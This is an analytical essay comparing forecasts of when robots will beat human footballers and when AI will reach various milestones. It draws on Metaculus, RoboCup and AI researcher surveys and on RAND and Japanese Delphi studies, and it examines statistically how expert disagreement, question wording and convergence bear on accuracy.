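Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from members of the public into a community forecast. Unlike the experts in the interviews, its members have to give numbers. In Metaculus' *When will robots win a game of association football* (2023), they give a distribution over dates for when robots will beat professional human players. The question opened in November 2023, and only nine people had answered it by May 2025.

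| Date of the forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters | Chance by the start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | September 2039 | August 2048 | January 2063 | 9 | about 52% |
| May 2025 | July 2036 | December 2044 | July 2058 | 9 | about 59% |

The last column is an estimate made by interpolation. In May 2025, the community gave a 50% chance by December 2044 and a 75% chance by July 2058, 13.6 years later. The start of 2050 comes 5.1 years after the median. If the probability rises in a straight line between the two dates, then

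P = 50% + 25% × (5.1 / 13.6) ≈ 59%

By the end of 2050, the probability that robots have won would be about 61%. The true curve probably rises faster just after the median than later, so both figures may be slightly too low. The forecasters also gave a 2.7% chance that robots would not have won by 2150.

Between October 2024 and May 2025, the median moved forward by more than three and a half years, although the number of forecasters stayed at nine. With so few people, one or two changes of mind can have a large effect. The median also varied over shorter periods. At another point around October 2024, Metaculus showed it at April 2047. Members can take part without knowing anything about robotics, so the median is best read as the opinion of a few interested people rather than an expert forecast.

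A related question on the site is whether RoboCup will announce before 2050 that robots have beaten professional players. The community gave this 55% in both October 2024 and May 2025. RoboCup could not truthfully announce a win that had not happened, so the announcement should be no more likely than the win. The May 2025 forecasts fit this, with the win at 59%, but in October 2024 the community gave the win 52%, slightly less than the announcement. Different people may have answered the two questions, or they may have imagined different kinds of match.

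More people have forecast the easiest milestone. Metaculus' *Will an anthropomorphic robot with artificial intelligence win* (2024) is about whether a humanoid robot will beat a professional in a penalty shootout before 2035. In October 2024, the combined forecast of 29 people was 75%, with a range of 30% to 83%. By September 2026, the combined forecast of 39 people was 55%, after moving seven points within a week.

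This 20-point fall is odd, because humanoid robots improved a great deal over the same two years. But the deadline was closer, and ten new forecasters had joined. Forecasters may also have considered the difficulty of organising a shootout and finding a professional willing to take part.

### Comparing the two groups

The Metaculus community gave robots roughly a 59% chance of beating professionals by 2050, while only 21% of the RoboCup respondents, who build the robots, expected a robot win. The first figure is a probability and the second is a share of respondents, and much of the gap could disappear if both groups answered the same question.

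The 59% is a probability, while the 21% is a share of respondents. If all 39 respondents had given the robots a 40% chance and the humans 60%, the average probability of a robot win would have been 40%, but none of them would have predicted one.

The survey answers do set limits on that average. Assume that each respondent named the result he or she thought most likely. Someone who chose a robot win out of the three possible results must have given it at least a one-third chance. Someone who chose a human win or a draw can have given the robots at most one half. For the whole group, the average probability of a robot win must therefore lie between these two values:

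lowest: (8 × 1/3 + 31 × 0) / 39 ≈ 7%

highest: (8 × 1 + 31 × 1/2) / 39 ≈ 60%

The Metaculus figure of 59% is barely within this range. To reach it, nearly all of the eight optimists would have to be certain of a robot win, and nearly everyone else would have to give the robots a 50% chance. Less extreme opinions would produce a lower average. For example, if the eight who expected a robot win gave it 65%, the four who expected a draw gave it 30% and the other 27 gave it 20%, the average would be about 30%. These inputs are invented, but they show that an average well above 21% is quite possible.

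The opponents also differ. Metaculus asked about professionals, who include players in minor leagues, while the RoboCup goal is to beat the world champions. If robots take ten years longer to beat the champions than to beat an ordinary professional team, the chance of beating the champions by the start of 2050 is the same as the chance of beating professionals by the start of 2040, which is about 35% on the May 2025 curve. With this adjustment and the invented probabilities above, the two groups would be only five percentage points apart.

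A win "by 2050" is also easier to achieve than a win in one particular match. If robots had a 20% chance in each of five independent matches before the deadline, their chance of winning at least once would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real matches would not be independent, since the robots would have many of the same weaknesses in each, but several attempts would still raise their chance of a win.

One difference works in the opposite direction. The RoboCup respondents had to assume that a match takes place in 2050 and predict its result, while the Metaculus forecasters had to allow for the possibility that nobody arranges one. If the forecasters saw a 20% chance of that, their 59% would imply a 74% chance of a robot win by 2050 given that the matches take place (0.59 / 0.8). They would then be more optimistic about the robots themselves than the 59% suggests.

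Finally, the RoboCup members probably answered between 2020 and 2022, while the Metaculus figure dates from May 2025. The Metaculus estimate rose by seven points in the seven months before that, so a gap of three to five years could matter a lot. These data don't show whether RoboCup members have also become more optimistic. Repeating the survey would help, especially if members gave a probability and the question specified the opponents.

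The two groups' dates are easier to reconcile. The RoboCup median for the first full match was 2040, and the Metaculus median for a win over professionals was the end of 2044, so someone could consistently hold both views.

There is therefore little evidence of a large disagreement between the two groups, although there could be one. The disagreement within the RoboCup community is clearer, because its members answered the same questions in the same survey. Their split over the 2050 result may exaggerate it, since two people who give the robots a 45% and a 55% chance of winning can name different winners while almost agreeing. Their dates for the first full match are stronger evidence of disagreement. Some respondents may have meant different kinds of match, but a person who expects one in 2025 and a person who expects one in 2100 almost certainly disagree about how fast robots will improve.

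## How far experts agree on dates for other robot and AI tasks

The forecasts for robot soccer come from 39 RoboCup members and a few dozen people on Metaculus. Surveys of AI researchers are far larger and include some questions about robots. They also repeat questions over the years and vary the wording at random, so their results can show how much a timeline depends on who answers and on the exact question.

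### Laundry, LEGO and a road race

The main series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, and its collaborators. For the first, in May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The survey covered 32 tasks, but each respondent saw only a few. Three tasks need a robot body, and about 30 people forecast each of these.

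AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when each task received about 250 forecasts. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

| Task | Years to a 50% chance, from mid-2016 | Approximate date | Change from the 2022 to the 2023 survey (95% interval) |
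|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.6 | Early 2022 | 0.7 years earlier (4.7 earlier to 3.4 later) |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, using non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 | Late 2024 | 0.4 years later (1.7 earlier to 2.6 later) |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 11.8 | Early 2028 | 3.5 years earlier (0.3 to 6.8 earlier) |

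The last column covers only respondents who named years for given probabilities. The surveys show no clear shift toward earlier or later dates for laundry or LEGO. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, found researchers more optimistic about LEGO than those surveyed in 2016, but this trend did not visibly continue from 2022 to 2023.

Of the three dates, only the road race's clearly moved, and even that could be chance. Grace and colleagues ran the same test on all 32 tasks. If no opinions had changed, one or two tasks would have passed by luck. Seven passed, so some of the changes are probably real, but the test doesn't show which.

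In 2023, respondents gave all three tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible by 2033. The date forecast for laundry in 2016 had passed before the 2022 survey began, so researchers were again forecasting a task that earlier respondents had expected to be feasible already. Respondents thought a robot that could install the electrical wiring in a new house without further human help would take much longer, at 17 years.

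Between 2022 and 2023, the average predicted date across all 32 tasks moved only one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Most of the single tasks were already predicted to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but the difference is still striking.

Perhaps few of these researchers work on robots, but *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives their 2016 task forecasts an overall Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

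### How the surveys combine the answers

All the dates above come from gamma curves that the researchers fitted to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, not from averaging dates that respondents wrote down. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its time scale, and a computer chooses the values that bring the curve closest to the three points. Two numbers usually cannot match three points exactly, so the fitted curve only approximates what the respondent said.

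The fitted curve can also extend far beyond the years for which a respondent gave probabilities. Suppose someone gives a task a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50. A gamma curve fitted to these answers reaches 50% after about 97 years, but the respondent might have named a very different year if asked.

Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so none can represent the view that something will never happen. In 2023, Grace and colleagues therefore replaced answers such as "never" with 100 million years, which gives a curve that stays close to zero for any period of practical interest.

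The second step is to combine the curves. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. If three experts give a robot a 5%, 20% and 95% chance of folding laundry by some date, the mean is 40%, which isn't close to any of their answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) instead uses the median for each year, which would be 20% here. If the most optimistic expert changed her answer from 95% to 25%, the median would stay at 20%, but the mean would fall to about 17%.

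Averaging dates instead of probabilities also produces different results. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents couldn't choose a year before 2012 but could choose one as late as 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean four decades later than the median.

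Fitting curves to experts' answers and combining them both require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. His reanalysis of the 2023 survey gives equal weight to two questions, one about automating all tasks and one about automating all occupations. In this analysis, the median expert saw a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The survey's best-known result, a 50% chance by 2047, comes from the tasks question alone. The results differ partly because experts gave much later dates for occupations, and probably also because the reanalysis reports the median expert instead of the mean curve.

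### Each expert's doubt and the differences between experts

In a combined forecast, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is simply the sum of two parts, one for the experts' own doubt and one for the differences between them:

variance of the combined curve = average variance of the experts' own curves + variance of the experts' mean dates

Suppose half of a group expects a milestone around 2035 and the other half around 2075, and each person's own curve has a standard deviation of 10 years. The two mean dates are each 20 years from 2055, so the combined variance is 10² + 20² = 500, and the combined standard deviation is about 22 years. A second group whose members all expected 2055, each with a standard deviation of 22 years, would have a combined curve with the same spread. Only the first group disagrees about the date, and more research might settle that disagreement.

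Individual answers to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues show how much doubt a typical expert reports. The researchers asked when AI systems would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are currently paid for. For half of these tasks, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 5 years and a 90% chance within 28.5. For the hardest milestone, a single system able to do 99% of them, the median respondent gave the same chances within 30 and 100 years, a gap of 70 years.

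Even that may understate how uncertain experts should be. The same survey included four questions about near-term events, such as the arrival of cars that need no driver in most conditions. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one of them.

The differences between experts are also large. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than a 60% chance. These probabilities already include each expert's own uncertainty, so that uncertainty can't explain the disagreement.

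Müller and Bostrom also describe a vote at a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research. Participants chose the earliest date at which they thought machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, six chose "within 10 years", 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Many of the participants were prominent researchers, and they shared a subject and had presumably read much of the same work.

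Müller and Bostrom's own survey has a standard deviation of 153 years for the 50% date, but a few extreme answers can greatly increase a standard deviation. If 162 people had answered 2040 and one had answered 4000, it would also have been about 153 years. The actual answers must have been more scattered than that, since one such outlier would have raised the mean only to 2052, below the survey's actual mean. Quartiles would have been a better measure of how far apart two typical respondents were.

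Surveys also treat "never" answers differently. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box and left those answers out of their averages. 4% of respondents ticked it for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date, so the published medians for 90% describe only respondents who gave a date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offered no such box. They interpreted any answer above 5,000 years as "never", and 15 of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one. In a 2016 survey by Oren Etzioni, a quarter of 80 distinguished AI researchers chose "never" for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. The surveys asked about different milestones, but the share of "never" answers probably also depends on how easy it is to give one.

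Researchers seem to regard their disagreement as moderate. In the 2023 survey, 671 of them said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". That is hard to reconcile with a survey in which half of the experts gave probabilities either below 1% or above 60%. Researchers may not know how much their colleagues' opinions vary, or may not think of 1% and 20% as very different.

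### Years or probabilities

In the surveys' most useful experiment, a random half of the respondents named years for fixed probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years.

In 2023, respondents who were asked to name years gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2040. Those who were asked for probabilities didn't reach 50% until 2057. Because respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, both groups should have had roughly the same opinions, so the 17-year gap must come almost entirely from the question format. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

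The effect was already present in 2016. Grace and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of each respondent's timeline and found a coefficient of −0.34 for people who named years, which means their timelines were about 29% shorter than those of the other half (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). The combined curves of 2023 differ by a factor of two, but that is a different measure, so it is unclear whether the effect has grown.

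Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight because neither survey shows which produces better forecasts. The gap may arise because people do not think far enough ahead when they have to name a year for a 90% chance, or because a list of fixed years leads them to give cautious, low probabilities for each. Respondents showed the effect despite their mathematical training, and 196 participants in 2023 gave impossible answers, with probabilities that fell over time.

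The same problem could affect robot soccer. The RoboCup questionnaire asked for the year of the first full match and the result of a match in 2050. If roboticists react to wording as AI researchers do, a survey that asks for the year of the first robot victory will make that victory seem closer than one that asks for the probability of a victory by 2050. A ten-year difference between two such surveys would not be good evidence that their respondents disagreed.

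### All tasks or all occupations

Answers to another pair of questions have differed even more. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | All tasks: 10% chance | All tasks: 50% chance | All occupations: 10% chance | All occupations: 50% chance |
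|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that was better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job. The dates for the two questions should therefore be close, but the 50% dates were 69 years apart in 2023 and more than a century apart in 2022. The surveys put the questions to different people, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers, but AI researchers as a group do not seem to have a consistent view of when machines will be able to replace them.

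Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have associated "occupations", but not "tasks", with physical work. If so, the later date is more relevant to robots, but nobody has tested this.

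Respondents may also have been thinking of when businesses would actually replace their workers, although both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". This could explain the gap only if many people overlooked or ignored that instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), nevertheless treats deployment as part of the question, stating that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models wrote most of the review's text, which human researchers checked and revised, so it is a less reliable guide to the questions' wording than the survey itself.

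Researchers generally did not expect manual work to be the last to be automated. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, 91 answers named jobs in computing and mathematics, more than any other group. The natural and social sciences followed with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts and media with 39. Some jobs in these groups need skilled hands or a fit body, but none of the five groups includes plumbers or builders. People may see the difficulties of their own work more easily than those of other people's. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America predicted a 50% chance that AI research would be automated within 124 years, compared with 11 years for truck driving.

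The gap between the 10% and 50% dates for all tasks also shrank, from 36 years in 2016 to 20 years in 2023. This could mean that researchers agreed more, that each was more certain, or only that a closer event leaves less room for doubt. The combined curve does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Region, conference and profession

In 2016, forecasts differed most by region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. The gap was wider between the two largest national groups, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many respondents who graduated in Asia were working elsewhere by then, so the difference may depend more on where people grew up or trained than on where they worked.

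The two regions agreed about some jobs, such as truck driver, for which the median was 10.2 years among Asian graduates and 10.6 among North Americans. They disagreed about some near dates as well as distant ones. The Asian median for a robot or program that could replace a shop assistant was 10 years and the North American median was 20, while for surgeons the medians were 31 and 41 years.

In 2023, experts who had studied in Asia still expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other experts did. The gap was 44 years in 2016, but the two figures are not exactly comparable because in 2023 the comparison was with all other regions combined. Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked at where people lived instead of where they had studied, and found no consistent effect on the dates they gave.

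The conference where they recruited a respondent was a better predictor in their survey. In the summer of 2018, they recruited people at two general AI conferences in Stockholm and at a conference in Prague devoted to human-level AI. For the four most demanding milestones, the Prague group's timelines were about half as long as the Stockholm group's, assuming the model used natural logarithms, as is usual. The difference probably has more to do with who attended the Prague conference than with what they learned there, since people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to go to a conference about it.

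Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the Prague group was less uncertain, because the gap between its 10% and 90% dates was about half as long as in the other group. But halving the number of years until each of the three dates also halves the gap between them. Relative to the length of their timelines, the Prague respondents were about as uncertain as everyone else for most of these milestones.

Müller and Bostrom found a similar but smaller difference. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2050 among the 29 of the hundred most cited AI authors who answered. But citations do not seem to matter in themselves. In both 2016 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found no significant link between a researcher's timeline and either citation count or years in the field, so listening only to the most senior experts would not have removed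 much of the disagreement.

Unlike these surveys, Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) singled out people who work on robots. In early 2017, Walsh surveyed 101 robotics experts, 200 AI experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website. All three groups forecast when a machine would be able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, the same milestone that Müller and Bostrom's respondents forecast.

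| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The robotics and AI experts gave almost the same dates, while the non-experts' dates for a 50% chance were more than two decades earlier than either group's. The two dates after 2100 are less reliable than the others because 2100 was the last year offered on Walsh's form. Anyone who expected a later date could choose only "after 2100" or "never".

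The non-experts reached the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players. The article also discussed jobs that computers might take over, and reading it may have made rapid progress seem more likely. The group does not represent the general public, since 85% held a degree.

Walsh also asked everyone which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. Robotics experts chose 29.0 on average, AI experts 31.1 and non-experts 36.5. The difference between the two groups of experts was small enough to be due to chance. Someone's profession is a poor guide to their forecast, because the standard deviation within each group was between 10 and 11 occupations, larger than any difference between the group averages. If the answers followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the non-experts would have chosen fewer occupations than the average roboticist.

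Robotics experts might still differ from other AI researchers about physical tasks such as folding laundry, which Walsh did not ask about. A roboticist who has watched a robot fail to fold a towel may give a later date for laundry than a colleague who works on language, even if both give 2065 for everything else.

Walsh's results also cast doubt on how carefully experts read definitions. Walsh asked when machines would match a typical human in most professions, while Grace and colleagues asked in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The second milestone is much harder and should come later, but the 50% date was 2061 both for Walsh's AI experts and in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Grace and colleagues described the two questions as almost identical. The two samples may have differed in optimism by just enough to hide the effect of the definition.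 It is at least as likely that many respondents reacted to the general idea of human-level AI and paid little attention to the details.

### The range of dates for general AI

Sarma and colleagues compare this kind of survey with other ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The survey estimate is 2047, but they put the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models based on trends in computing power, in the 2030s. Some forecasters they consider credible, including leaders of AI companies, expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years of early 2026.

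Some of this range exists because the survey's milestone requires machines to be better at every task, which is harder than doing most valuable work. The survey's respondents also answered in October 2023, more than two years before the review, and had moved their date by 13 years in the previous year. If they had kept moving it at close to that rate, most of the gap between them and the markets would have disappeared.

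Sarma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. They write that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also estimate that wording alone can move a date by 10 to 15 years. That may be slightly too low, since the two ways of asking about all tasks in the 2023 survey gave dates 17 years apart.

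## What disagreement among experts shows

Differences in wording explain part of the gap between expert timelines, but experts still disagree by decades. This suggests that none of them knows the date, but it does not follow that everyone else may as well ignore them.

### The argument from disagreement

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Experts name different dates for the same milestone.
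2. The milestone can happen for the first time on only one date, so most of the experts are wrong.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which expert is right, if any of them is.
4. Therefore, the experts do not know the date.
5. Therefore, their forecasts are worthless.

The first two premises do not always hold. Experts often have different milestones in mind, and when they disagree about probabilities instead of exact dates, a single outcome may not prove any of them wrong.

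If the experts with the best short-range records all gave similar long-range dates, those dates would deserve more weight. That agreement could overturn the claim that nobody can tell who is right. A 2022 forecasting tournament has since made it possible to check for such agreement.

If all three premises hold, the experts do not know the date. Even if one of them names the right year, that is a lucky guess, because equally able colleagues reached other years from the same evidence. But the experts may still know something less exact. Suppose five of them expect a robot victory in 2030, 2040, 2040, 2060 and 2100. Their forecasts span 70 years, but none of them expects a victory before 2030, which is all that someone making plans for 2028 needs to know. They could be wrong about that too, but their disagreement about the date is no reason to think they are.

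### How wrong the experts must be

The spread of a group's dates sets a lower limit on its members' average error, whatever the true date is. The earliest and latest of the five dates are 70 years apart, so their errors add up to 70 years if the true date lies between them and more if it doesn't. For the same reason, the errors of the next pair, 2040 and 2060, add up to at least 20 years. The remaining expert, who also said 2040, may be exactly right. The five errors therefore total at least 90 years, an average of at least 18 years each.

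This is also the average distance from the group's median, 2040:

(10 + 0 + 0 + 20 + 60) / 5 = 18

The two figures agree because the median lies between the two dates of every pair. The same pairing works for any group, so in general

average absolute error ≥ average distance from the group's median

The five experts' forecasts will be off by an average of 18 years if robots first win in 2040, and by 20 years if the first win is in 2050.

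This limit can be worked out before the match is played. The argument from disagreement is right that a group whose dates are this far apart includes people who will be badly wrong. But the limit applies to the average member, so one expert could still be exactly right, or the group's combined forecast could be close.

### Why the average can be close when the experts are not

The mean of the five dates is 2054. If robots first win in 2050, the experts are off by 20 years on average, but the mean is off by only four because the early and late errors largely cancel.

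Squared errors show exactly how much cancels. Let d be one expert's date, m the group's mean and t the true date. Each expert's error has two parts:

d − t = (d − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the experts gives the variance of the forecasts, plus (m − t)², plus a term that contains the average of d − m. That average is zero, because distances above and below a mean cancel. What is left can be rearranged as

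(m − t)² = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

If the true date is 2050, the average squared error is 640 and the variance is 624. The difference is 16, the square of four years.

A variance is never negative, so the squared error of the mean can't be larger than the experts' average squared error. The two terms on the right usually rise and fall together, so the minus sign doesn't mean that disagreement makes a group more accurate. If the expert who said 2100 had said 2060, the variance would have been only 144, but the average squared error would have fallen too, to 160. The new mean, 2046, would have missed by four years, just as the original mean did, even though the experts would have disagreed far less.

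Now suppose that robots first win in 2130. All five experts are too early, by between 30 and 100 years. Their average squared error is 6,400, and 6,400 − 624 = 5,776, so the mean forecast misses by 76 years. The experts' average error is also 76 years, so averaging their forecasts does not reduce the error in years. Averaging reduces that error only if some experts are too early and others too late, and reduces it a lot only if their errors roughly cancel. If the true date is 2090, one expert is ten years too late, but the other four are 30 to 60 years too early, and the mean still misses by 36 years.

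More experts would not solve this problem. Suppose the experts' errors are centred on zero, each with a standard deviation of 20 years, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The mean of n experts then has a typical error of

20 × √(r + (1 − r)/n) years

If the errors are independent, r is zero, and the typical error is about nine years for five experts and less than one year for 500. If r is 0.5, the typical error is about 15 years for five experts and still 14 for 500. Robot builders' errors are likely to be correlated, since they read the same papers, work with the same machines and may all have seen the same roadmap.

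### When agreement is evidence

If all five experts had said 2040, their average error could be as low as zero, but it would have no upper limit, and all of them could be wrong by 50 years.

Whether agreement is evidence depends on how it came about. Suppose each of five experts is right 70% of the time on questions such as whether robots will win by 2050, and all five say yes. Someone who started out undecided should then put the odds of a win at

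(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

provided that the experts made up their minds independently. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds are only 7 to 3, the same as for one expert alone. An outsider who sees five matching answers can't tell the two cases apart without knowing how the experts reached them.

Delphi surveys make part of this visible, because anyone can compare the first round with the later ones.

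### The RAND study of 1964

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) described an early Delphi survey with forecasts extending 50 years or more. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel, for example, first listed possible breakthroughs, then gave probabilities for when each would happen, and later saw the majority opinion.

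On the questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the experts' answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its initial size. It shrank most for science (to 60%) and least for automation (to 73%).

Some of the change in the experts' answers had little to do with persuasion. Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel early on about computers becoming the most significant source of intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers amounted to "never". They replaced this with a question about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. For the last round, they added that the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. By then the quartiles were 1984 and 2000, but the panel was answering a different and much easier question and had not changed its mind about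 the original.

The science panel's median forecast for the widespread use of drugs that alter personality moved even more, from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, and the wording again changed between rounds. The panel probably never had a firm opinion about the date if its median could move 67 years in three rounds.

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that people joined and left the panels between rounds, and that some questions with widely scattered answers were not repeated. The five-eighths figure therefore leaves out cases where agreement might have been hardest to reach. News may also have influenced the answers. Between June 1963 and January 1964, nobody who answered both the first and last questionnaires raised their probability of a major war within ten years, and Gordon and Helmer thought that events in those seven months had made people more hopeful.

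They also accepted that showing people the group's answers exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" than a meeting does. They could not tell from their own data how much of the convergence came from such pressure and how much from good reasons, and they recommended research into this.

Experts also disagreed more about events they expected to happen later. For an event with a median date x years away, the quartiles were on average about 2x/3 and 5x/3 years away, a gap of about x years. The May 2025 Metaculus forecast for robots beating professionals has similar proportions, with a median nearly 20 years away and quartiles 22 years apart, but those quartiles reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between forecasters.

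Gordon and Helmer's pattern gives a rough minimum for the average error. A quarter of the experts are at least x/3 years below the median and another quarter are at least 2x/3 years above it, so the average distance from the median is at least

(1/4)(x/3) + (1/4)(2x/3) = x/4

If experts made forecasts in 2026 with a median of 2050, the average expert would be off by at least six years, even after several rounds of written discussion.

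### The Japanese surveys

Japan has the longest series of Delphi surveys. Since 1971, the government has published a new one about every five years, asking experts when they expect hundreds of technologies to arrive. The first covered 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149. Yokoo (2011), *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, attributes convergence simply to some respondents giving up their own view for the mainstream one.

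Agreement was one of the programme's aims. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016) explains that the government wanted a common vision to guide industry, and that a survey let experts reach a consensus without confronting each other in person. In 1972, ministries used the results to encourage companies to back the fax machine. A forecast like this may come true partly because the government acted on it. About 70% of the topics in the first five surveys came about at least in part, but the influence of policy makes it harder to take this record as proof that the experts could predict the future.

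Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, examined how a second survey round changes experts' answers. In September 2014, 4,309 experts answered questions on 932 topics, and 1,933 of them answered again in October after seeing the results. They predicted when each technology would be technically possible and when it would be in use in society. The first four rows of the table count only changes of more than one year.

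| Change in the second round | Technically possible | In use in society |
|---|---|---|
| Topics with a narrower quartile range | 41% | 57% |
| Topics with a wider quartile range | 9% | 9% |
| Topics with a later median | 22% | 25% |
| Topics with an earlier median | 6% | 6% |
| Individual dates left unchanged | 85% | 82% |
| Individual dates moved towards the most common answer | 11% | 13% |
| Individual dates moved away from it | 4.7% | 4.7% |

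Experts changed fewer than one-fifth of their individual dates, but those changes narrowed the range on about half the topics. Roughly 70% of the changed dates moved towards the most common answer. Experts who had named very early dates tended to move them later, and those who had named dates after 2030 tended to move them earlier, often by five or ten years.

Some of this apparent conformity would probably have happened anyway. Someone who guesses 2045 one month, with no firm reason, is likely to guess something less extreme the next month even without seeing other people's answers. Measuring this effect would require a comparison group that answered twice without feedback, which the survey didn't have.

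The two rounds also had different participants, since fewer than half of the experts returned for the second. In the first round, the answers of those who returned differed from the answers of those who dropped out by more than the overall results differed between rounds. When Yokoo and Koshiba compared only the people who answered twice, the range still narrowed on 40% to 50% of the topics, so the dropouts do not explain all of the narrowing.

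A second round can also hide a good minority opinion. Yokoo and Koshiba recall a survey from a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986. Some respondents had suggested that progress might come early, but the combined result did not reflect this. The organisers of the 2014 survey therefore based their main analysis on the first-round answers, which the experts gave before seeing each other's.

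Cloning is another example. Just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, Japanese experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Dolly had been born in July 1996, so a Scottish laboratory had probably already done what they thought was almost two decades away. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which doesn't reflect the views of far-sighted minorities. That criticism is fair if some respondents expected cloning soon, but if hardly any did, no way of combining their answers would have helped.

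Experts can also repeat the same error from one survey to the next. Over several decades, successive large groups of experts expected a way to prevent the spread of cancer within about 15 to 20 years, and the predicted date moved later with each survey. Because their errors were all in the same direction, averaging their predictions would not have produced a good forecast.

### Whether convergence improves accuracy

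Neither the RAND study nor the Japanese comparison of rounds tested whether later answers were closer to the truth. By the last RAND round, three-quarters of the automation panel's answers implied at least an even chance that the IQ-test machine would exist by 2000, but no machine could do this by then. The space panel's range had shrunk to 63% of its original size, and Gordon and Helmer's summary of the forecasts for 2000 included people landing on Mars, which had not happened by then. These two failures show that a panel can converge and still be wrong, but not that convergence makes forecasts worse.

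Conformity alone can make individual experts more accurate, even if the group learns nothing. Suppose the five experts with dates from 2030 to 2100 each move halfway towards the median, only to avoid standing out. Their dates become 2035, 2040, 2040, 2050 and 2070. The lowest average error possible falls from 18 years to nine, so the group appears to know much more, but its median is still 2040.

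| First robot win | Average error before | Average error after | Error of the median, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 20 years | 11 years | 10 years |
| 2100 | 46 years | 53 years | 60 years |

Experts who move towards the median become more accurate if it was fairly close to the right answer and less accurate if it was far off. Either way, anyone who uses the median gets the same forecast as before. The narrowing in Gordon and Helmer's study could have come from even less conformity than this, because a range shrinks to five-eighths of its width if everyone moves three-eighths of the way to the median.

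To show that a group has learned something, researchers would need questions with known answers, and the group's median would have to move closer to the truth than it does when people simply answer twice. In the Japanese survey, the median tended to move later, but many of the dates are too far ahead to tell whether this was an improvement. Sackman's doubts about the method are therefore understandable. A narrow final range should not be given more weight than the first-round answers unless there is separate evidence that the discussion helped.

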